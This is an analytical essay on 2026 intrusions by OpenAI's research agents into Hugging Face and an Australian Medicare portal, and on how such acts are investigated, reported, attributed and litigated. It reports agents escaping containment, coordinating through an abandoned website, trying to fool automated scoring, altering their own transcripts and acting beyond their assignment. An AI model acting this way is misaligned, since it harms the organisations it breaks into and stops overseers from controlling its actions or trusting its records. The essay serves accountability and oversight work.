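Two US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the second week of September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and called the company's decisions before the breach "reckless". He asked OpenAI to provide, by 1 October, internal communications, technical records and the reasons for its leaders' decisions. He also accused the company of leaving important details out of its technical report and giving the independent investigators too little to work with.

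Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He also asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and set a deadline of 24 September for the answers. He noted that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site for weeks to communicate with one another.

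The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the German site by June and cut off access to it. If so, the company left out something important when it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. But Blumenthal was passing on their research and asking OpenAI to respond, so his letter does not establish that they were right.

OpenAI responded to Hawley's investigation through the press. A spokesperson told Kapko that the incident was "an important moment for AI safety" and that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Neither senator appears to have released a fuller answer since the deadlines passed.

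At a Senate hearing around the end of September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's incidents. The result, he said, would read "like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession. The comparison shows well how serious the conduct was, but it ignores the main legal difficulty. An employee who hacks a company normally means to, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the hacks. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also quotes a former Justice Department official who would not rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in its current form.

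It is unclear whether the FBI ever opened an investigation. The bureau declined to comment on 23 July (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). Four days later, the Hungarian newspaper Népszava said in a headline that the FBI was now investigating (*Már az FBI is nyomoz az AI-ügynök ellenőrizetlen támadása után*, 2026). But Tucker reported on 24 September that the bureau had not publicly announced any investigation. Tucker's report is better evidence of what the FBI had said publicly, though it would not rule out a confidential inquiry.

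Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called autonomous attacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in mid-September. He told Hawley that the bureau had to concentrate its resources on people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the companies in these cases fits that description. Patel did not rule out investigating careless developers, but he gave them little reason to expect it. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said more broadly that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

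Hugging Face has not seemed to be preparing to sue. In the July announcement, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its models for cyber defence.

### Australia's taskforce and inquiry

The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. It also said it would look into whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. As far as is publicly known, the government has not announced a finding.

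OpenAI apologised in a statement dated 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and that it should have handled its response better. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public. He described the government's task as capturing the benefits of AI while reducing its risks.

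On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. According to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026), Kwon apologised again and promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately in future, even if it had only partial information. He also promised more monitoring while the company trains new models. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report them.

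Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any such breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

These admissions were useful, and the documents tabled in November added facts OpenAI had not volunteered. But the inquiry had not led to a penalty by early December. The government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, which may help explain why Albanese was so conciliatory after the apology. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

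### What harm did the agents do?

Hugging Face suffered the most serious intrusion that anyone has described in detail. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied material from users' private datasets and files, and put some of it in public datasets on the site. They changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a Hugging Face product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or services, and by 28 July it had found no other intrusion as severe.

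In the Medicare case, OpenAI has found no evidence that its model accessed anyone's medical records. The model did run commands on a government server, read internal files and write some of its own. The statistics it took were totals rather than information about individual patients. OpenAI reported that its agents did not obtain individual records from the other three Australian websites either.

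Nobody has reported an injury from any of these incidents, and neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia appears to have published what it spent on investigating and repairing its systems. A court would need those figures to decide on compensation. Some of the reassurance about the incidents depends on OpenAI's searches of its own records, and OpenAI's first account of the Medicare breach was wrong about the credentials. Kwon told the inquiry that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find more victims.

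## How can investigators establish what an AI agent did?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 intrusions comes from the companies whose agents carried them out. To check what a company says, an outside investigator has to learn of the incident, stop anyone from deleting the records, obtain them, work out what happened and prove it in court. AI agents leave more evidence than most human intruders, often including a written account of their reasoning. But the developer usually holds the best evidence, and there may be too much for anyone to read.

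### Learning of the incident

Hugging Face detected the intruding agents with its own monitoring tools, which use AI to flag suspicious patterns. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents they were, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Services Australia did not notice when an agent entered its Medicare portal.

When victims don't notice what an agent did, investigators depend on developers to report it, and some do so voluntarily. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

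Three laws require some reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
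| SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to a new state office | Closely follows California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
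| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ enormously. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million.

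The triggers matter more, because the American laws might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has suggested damage on that scale. The remaining trigger, for deception, applies only if the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly dispute that last condition. The Medicare breach fits SB 53 even less well.

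The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the hacking.

All three deadlines also run from when the developer learns of an incident, so none of them would have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach. A developer that searches its records carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't.

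### Preserving the records

Records can disappear for innocent reasons, such as when companies delete old logs to save money or security staff wipe compromised machines to remove an intruder. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected parts of its system. OpenAI kept a copy of the storage when it shut down the service that its agents had taken over in early July. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model, which was sensible for safety but prevented the independent investigators from running it.

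In the United States, a company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Until then, its ordinary deletion schedule usually applies. If it loses electronic records after the duty begins, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, for at least six months. The shop owner's price-checking agent would not normally count as high-risk.

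A letter can put a company on notice to preserve evidence. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material, including records of earlier break-ins by its agents and of any staff concerns about the tests. They warned that failing to do so could lead to "spoliation sanctions", court penalties for destroying evidence. The letter was only a request, but after receiving it OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit.

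### What each record can prove

The developer or deployer normally holds every record in this table except the last.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which commands the agent ran, and in what order | Why it ran them, or whether the log is complete |
| Model reasoning | What the model wrote as it planned its next step | Everything that influenced its choice |
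| Prompts | What people asked the agent to do | Instructions it picked up elsewhere |
| Model version and settings | Which model ran, and with which safeguards | What the model did on a particular occasion |
| Permissions | Which systems and accounts the agent was allowed to use | Whether it stayed within those limits |
| Victim's server logs | What happened on the victim's machines, independently of the developer | Who set the task, and often which model carried it out |

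Hugging Face's logs held more than 17,000 events, enough to reconstruct a timeline of the attack. But the company could not tell which model was behind it, and wrongly suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. Only a comparison with OpenAI's own records connected the attack to OpenAI's agents.

The agents' prompts help show what OpenAI did not order. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR and Redwood Research, 2026) that the agents were instructed to exploit one particular weakness in a target program and warned that any other method would fail the test. But the agents later sent one another requests and assignments, so the original prompts were only part of the direction they received.

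The agents' reasoning revealed details that server logs alone could not have, and these changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had described agents trying to steal the answers to a test. The independent investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had already decided their task was impossible, and they also recognised that the attack fell outside their assignment.

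A model's written reasoning needs to be treated with care as evidence, because researchers have repeatedly found that models leave out things that influenced their answers. It may also become less useful. Blumenthal pointed out that OpenAI had called its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, "less monitorable", and that safety researchers had warned that changes to the model's design could make a similar investigation harder.

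### Consent and compulsion

Investigators can ask a company for its records or force it to hand them over. Asking is often quicker, but the company then decides what to share.

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. A state attorney general can issue one during an investigation, before suing anyone. Police can ask a judge for a search warrant, but they need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. A victim can demand documents too, but generally has to file a lawsuit first.

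The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows how much a subpoena can demand. The office issued it on 20 August under the state's consumer protection law and gave OpenAI until 14 September to comply. Its 16 requests covered the names of everyone involved in the tests, all material on the research model, and every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to identify who had destroyed it and why. Someone at the company also had to swear that the documents were authentic and the response was complete.

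The subpoena's technical instructions suit emails better than agents' records. They call for most electronic documents as page images, in folders of no more than 1,000, on a CD-ROM, DVD or external drive. Databases can stay in their original format, which helps because a single agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

A company can object to a subpoena or negotiate its scope. If it refuses to comply, the attorney general generally has to ask a court to enforce it. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. Duball also mentions reports of a widening FTC probe.

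A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. OpenAI's outside lawyers had help from experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and OpenAI might argue that the experts' work is protected as well. Courts sometimes reject this argument. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. The underlying logs don't become confidential just because a lawyer has asked someone to analyse them.

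### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research got their access with OpenAI's consent. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. These covered which models took part, what prompts they received, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's own investigation. They also could not examine the agents' activities in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network.

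OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general terms of the investigation. It limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. But they stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The original plan gave the investigators only two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the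 relevant messages.

That was a good check, because outsiders can rarely confirm directly that a company has handed over everything. The messages and transcripts came from different sources, so a large gap in one would probably have shown up in the other. But OpenAI supplied both, and the investigators found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts.

Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they gave most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an agent's deceptive conduct without making clear that it was deceptive. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes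 Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The model's safeguards also hindered the analysis until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. Hugging Face had run into the same problem in July. Commercial AI services blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Investigators could likewise run a different model inside a developer's offices. The model under investigation would then not be reviewing its own conduct, and the developer would not have to send its secrets to a competitor.

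### Was it a good precedent?

OpenAI brought in Wijk and colleagues while its own investigation was still under way, shared unredacted transcripts with them and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Their published report was unflattering to OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's own report disappointing because it included little about the company's decisions and safety culture. He was astonished by how much more he learned from the independent report.

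Blumenthal objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided only one week of data. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so in practice he was right about the week. He also asked whether the investigators had seen all the prompts and the logs of how OpenAI had launched and coordinated the agents.

The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. This weakness seems harder to correct for than OpenAI's right to redact, because readers can't see which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

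Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned and raised money for AI safety. These ties do not show that the evaluators' findings are wrong, but the criticism would be easier to answer if people with other views could check the transcripts.

I would separate two uses of the precedent.

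The access worked well for finding out what the agents did, but it was not meant for investigating OpenAI's own conduct. None of the seven questions covered why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, or why OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. A court would want to know both when deciding whether the company had been careless.

It also fell short of what METR considers a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. That could take weeks or months.

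Outside investigators still need an AI company's consent to get access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, who will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that it fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Proving it in court

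Courts admit computer records fairly readily. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record must show that it is what they claim. A witness can do this by explaining the system that produced the record and showing that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has often been enough. Matching hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, can show that a copy is exact.

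The hearsay rule excludes many statements made outside court because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. It applies only to statements by people, so courts generally don't apply it to logs that a machine produces automatically. The rule presumably wouldn't exclude an agent's written reasoning either, even though nobody can cross-examine the agent.

An OpenAI employee could truthfully certify that a transcript is the one the company stored, but that would not prove that every line of it is accurate. The victim's server logs help to check the transcript because they come from a separate system. If both records show the same command at the same time, a jury has good reason to believe them.

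No jury could read 1,300 transcripts, but the rules of evidence allow a party to present a summary of very long records if the other side can inspect the originals. A summary written by AI may be inaccurate, however. In 2025 a federal rules committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same test as expert testimony. That test requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied.

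Much of the AI analysis from the six days at OpenAI would be unlikely to pass that test, because the investigators could not check all of it and did not know how often it was wrong. A prosecutor or claimant would do better to choose a few dozen important passages, have a human expert read them in full and match them to the victim's logs.

The METR and Redwood report is hearsay if someone offers it to prove what the agents did, so its authors would probably have to testify. The hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, so OpenAI's report would be easier to use against OpenAI, which gives companies a reason to publish less.

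### An accident board for AI

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI want Congress to create a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. They argue that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The proposed agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. It could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and would have to limit it to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information and give the agency priority over others to avoid duplicate investigations.

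The transportation board also relies on technical staff from manufacturers and airlines, but it excludes the companies' lawyers and writes the final report itself. An AI board that worked this way could have OpenAI's researchers explain the company's systems without letting OpenAI choose the dates or the questions.

Federal law bans the use of the transportation board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but claimants can use its staff's factual reports. The ban makes it easier for companies to speak openly about their mistakes. It also means a board could establish exactly what an agent did and still leave the victim to prove who was at fault.

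By the time a full report on an AI incident came out, the models it described might be long obsolete. The transportation board took about 20 months to finish its report on the Uber crash in Tempe, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. An AI board would need to publish the basic facts early, as the transportation board often does, and leave the deeper causes for later.

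Congress would also have to define which incidents the board could investigate. Under SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, the board might have had no power to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A definition covering any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would include both that incident and the Medicare portal one, and a developer could apply it without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It would also bring in many trivial cases, so the board would need to be free to decline most of them.

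## How is an agent's act traced to a person or company?

Tracing an agent's act to a person or company takes two steps. Investigators first link the act to an account and to whoever controls it (technical attribution), and a court then decides whether that person or company is responsible (legal attribution). Investigators can often complete the first step with ordinary business records, if several companies have kept them and will hand them over. For the second, courts have fairly well-developed rules for people who use agents and businesses that run them, but the rules for companies that develop the models are much less settled.

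The example of the shop owner whose agent copied a rival's price list illustrates both steps. So far the owner has been the agent's deployer. Suppose instead that the owner subscribes to a shopping agent run by a startup. The startup is then the deployer, and the owner is the agent's user. The startup pays a developer for access to an AI model and a tool provider for a web browser that the agent can operate on a rented server.

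### From the rival's log to the shop owner

The rival's server log would show the time of the login, the account used, an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and a line of text naming the visitor's browser. The account would point to the wrong person, because the agent used a password belonging to one of the rival's staff. The browser name is also unreliable because anyone can fake it, as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard.

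That leaves the IP address. A public directory would show that it belongs to a cloud company. With a subpoena, the rival's lawyers could learn that the customer using the address at that moment was the tool provider. The tool provider's records would lead to the startup, and the startup's records to the owner's subscription and the request for prices. Each company knows only its own customer, so the trail ends at the first one that has deleted its records.

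Because IP addresses change and many customers can share one, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, consider them an unreliable way to identify a particular agent. They find a similar weakness in access tokens, the digital passes that let software use a service on someone's behalf. A token works with only one service, so it cannot link an agent's actions there to its actions elsewhere. Even OpenAI, which had all its own records, took nine days to recognise its agents as the intruders at Hugging Face.

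### Identifiers and signed requests

An agent identifier is a unique label that an agent would show to every service it uses. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed such labels to link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The label has to identify one running copy of the agent, because a startup may run thousands of copies for different subscribers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a model's name or version number is not enough, since every agent built from the same release shares it. Services would also have to recognise the labels, and no scheme is in general use yet.

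Signed requests are more developed. The company running an agent creates two matching digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. Each time the agent sends a request to a website, it uses the secret key to compute a signature and includes the address of the public key. The website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. If it does, the request came from someone who holds the secret key that pairs with the one published at that address.

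The agent's operator has to sign its requests and the website has to check the signatures, although the website can leave the checking to the company that handles its traffic. OpenAI signs its agents' requests, and an Amazon service for running agents does so by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, check signatures. Signing is still rare on the wider web.

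A valid signature does not show that a request is authorised. The shopping agent could use the stolen password and still sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major designed the system for honest operators, and a dishonest one could abandon its web address and set up another. Still, if the agent had signed its requests from the startup's usual address, the rival would have known whom to call and would not have needed two subpoenas.

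Signing for a whole company reveals little about its customers, and Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals. An identifier that followed one person's agent from site to site would reveal much more. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone who asks an agent to find a flight to a job interview, accommodate a medical condition and keep the trip secret from their employer. Websites that pooled their records could learn what the person was trying to do as well as which pages the agent opened. Flanagan adds that a service can often check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who granted it.

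### Registers of agents

An identifier can show that a particular agent was involved, but the victim also needs somebody to sue. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a public register of agents, modelled on company registration. Someone suing a company doesn't have to find its shareholders, because the company register gives an address where the company accepts legal papers. An agent's entry would likewise name an accountable person or business.

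Hadfield would require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, much as American employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. Companies would then want to register their agents, and a government could shut an agent out of the market by cancelling its registration. The United States has no register specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots.

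A public register would expose what many people use agents for. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more private version, in which each agent shows a pseudonym that works like a number plate. A third-party registry records who is behind each pseudonym and would reveal this through a legal process if the agent caused harm. They think companies could start one without new legislation. But a registry that holds everyone's names is an obvious target for thieves, and somebody who plans to misuse an agent is unlikely to register voluntarily.

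Other proposals try to make registration attractive. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes giving legal protections to people who register their agents and asking those in the top tier to post a bond as a financial guarantee. US Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026 that would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

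None of this would have helped the rival much. A duty to check registrations works when two parties choose to do business, but the rival never chose to deal with the shopping agent. Its server accepted a valid password. To catch the agent at login, the rival would have to require a registration or proof of being human from every visitor, which would inconvenience its own staff.

### Identity checks by model and cloud providers

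Model developers and cloud companies could instead check who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The websites that agents visit would not have to do anything. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identity documents before giving them access to certain models. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. Where no such check exists, a provider may have only an email address and a payment card to identify a customer.

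Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks for risky activities, such as renting AI chips, but doubt that anyone could apply "know your customer" rules effectively across the whole economy. Identity checks also leave copies of people's documents with more companies, any of which might lose them. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

### Where tracing fails

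All of these methods have trouble with stolen accounts, open-weight models and chains of agents. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without an account at the developer. A chain forms when one agent passes parts of its task to others. In Farrar (2026), *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, describes agents that distribute work among thousands of sub-agents, and says that no human could easily reconstruct what happened.

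| Method | Stolen account or key | Open-weight model | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and account records | Lead to the account's owner instead of the thief | The developer has no records, but a cloud company may | Each company can identify only its own customer |
| Agent identifier | The thief's agent carries the victim's label | The user can remove the label | Sub-agents have no useful label unless the first agent passes one on |
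| Signed request | The signature stays valid until websites stop accepting the key | The user can leave requests unsigned | Shows whose key signed the request, but not who set the task |
| Register | Names the victim | The user can decline to register | Works only if each sub-agent is linked to a registered agent |
| Identity check | Identifies the account's owner | The developer has no customer to check, but a cloud company may | The developer knows the startup but not its subscribers |

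Engineers can make some of these failures rarer. Drake (2026) proposes a registry that ties an agent's identity to a security chip in a physical machine, since a thief can't copy a chip as easily as a password. The proposal is one person's draft, and no internet standards group has adopted it.

The methods work best on legitimate businesses that make mistakes. This weakness may matter less because every company known to be behind the 2026 intrusions was a legitimate business. But signatures would probably not have identified OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no reason to set them up for traffic it did not expect.

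### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Once investigators know whose agent it was, a court has to decide the legal consequences. Lawyers already use "agent" to mean a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. The principal is bound by what the agent does with actual authority, which the principal has granted, or with apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or behaviour lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. For example, a shop that puts someone behind its till cannot refuse to honour a sale on the grounds that it had privately told that person not to sell anything.

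An AI agent is not strictly an agent in American law, because it isn't a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of agency law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Courts can still apply ideas from agency law. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects them to look at the permissions, passwords and instructions a company gave its AI agent, and at how the company presented the agent's authority to others.

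Contracts are the easiest case. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because a program made it without human review. If the shopping agent orders 50 boxes of paper, the owner will probably have to pay for them. But the Act applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it leaves courts to decide when that is. The owner would have a better argument against paying if the agent had ordered 50,000 boxes and the seller should have realised something was wrong.

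E-SIGN does not help the rival, which never made a contract with anyone. The law on employers is more useful. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs, even if it told them not to act that way. If a delivery driver speeds against company rules and hits a cyclist, the company is liable, though it normally isn't if the driver was on a private trip. By analogy, the shopping agent seems to have been doing its job when it logged in, because it did so to get the prices it had been asked for.

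The analogy is imperfect because the delivery company is liable for something its driver did wrong, whereas the law gives an AI agent no duties of its own. The agent therefore cannot be legally careless, and there is no wrong for the company to answer for. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) lists the "state of mind" of AI agents among the questions that courts are likely to find contentious. The rival would have to persuade a court to judge the login as if a human employee had done it, or prove that the owner or the startup was itself at fault.

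### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI system concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount within days, and was refused.

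Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

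The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of what Air Canada's argument about the chatbot amounted to, though news reports often quote it as the airline's own words. Air Canada never explained the argument, so the case was not a hard test of it.

Rivers did not treat the airline as automatically responsible, either. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. This was easy because Moffatt was a customer and had kept a screenshot. The rival was not the startup's customer and did not rely on anything the agent told it.

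The decision's treatment of missing evidence would help the rival more. Air Canada did not provide evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have supported the airline's case. A court might draw the same inference against a startup that withheld its agent's logs without a good reason.

Hedley (2024), a law scholar, considered *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. That is fair, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. But it would be surprising if a higher court let a company deny responsibility for its own website.

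### California's AB 316

California has made this conclusion law. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, applies to civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

No defendant was known to have won with that argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites Air Canada's attempt to use it, and explains that the bill was meant to rule the defence out in advance. Technology companies and the state chamber of commerce objected that courts might read the bill as banning any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025, senators amended the bill to clarify that a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

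The rival would still have to prove that the login came from the startup's agent and caused a loss, along with every other element of its claim.

AB 316 may therefore change less than it seems to. The startup could not tell a jury that the agent acted on its own, but it could make a similar argument, that nobody could have foreseen an agent finding a password in a public file and using it. Foreseeability depends on evidence, though, and the rival could point to the many reports since the summer of 2026 of other agents doing this.

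### Who is responsible for the price list?

The rival would naturally start with the shop owner, and would need the owner's original request, any messages in which the agent asked for approval, and evidence of what the owner did with the list. The best argument for holding the owner responsible is that they set the task and gained from the result. Their best defense is that comparing prices is an ordinary request that doesn't suggest a break-in. The answer could depend on small details. An owner who wrote "get them however you can", or who noticed that the list was marked confidential and used it anyway, would be much more likely to be held responsible. A prosecutor would also have to prove the owner's intent.

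The startup had more control, because it decided which tools the agent could use and could have blocked it from entering passwords that its user had not supplied. The rival would want the startup's standing instructions to the agent, the agent's settings and logs, and any complaints about earlier incidents. In its defence, the startup could point out that it had never asked for the rival's prices. It might also be able to show that it had forbidden the agent to use other people's passwords and had good reason to believe the model would follow that instruction.

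A recent case makes the startup's position look worse. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts, and a federal court temporarily banned the agent from doing this. According to Baker McKenzie, the judge thought Amazon would probably succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and did not accept that an agent automatically has its user's permission to enter a website. The ban is on hold during an appeal, so this may change. But Perplexity's customers had at least given it their own passwords, while nobody with a right to the rival's database had given the startup's shopping agent anything.

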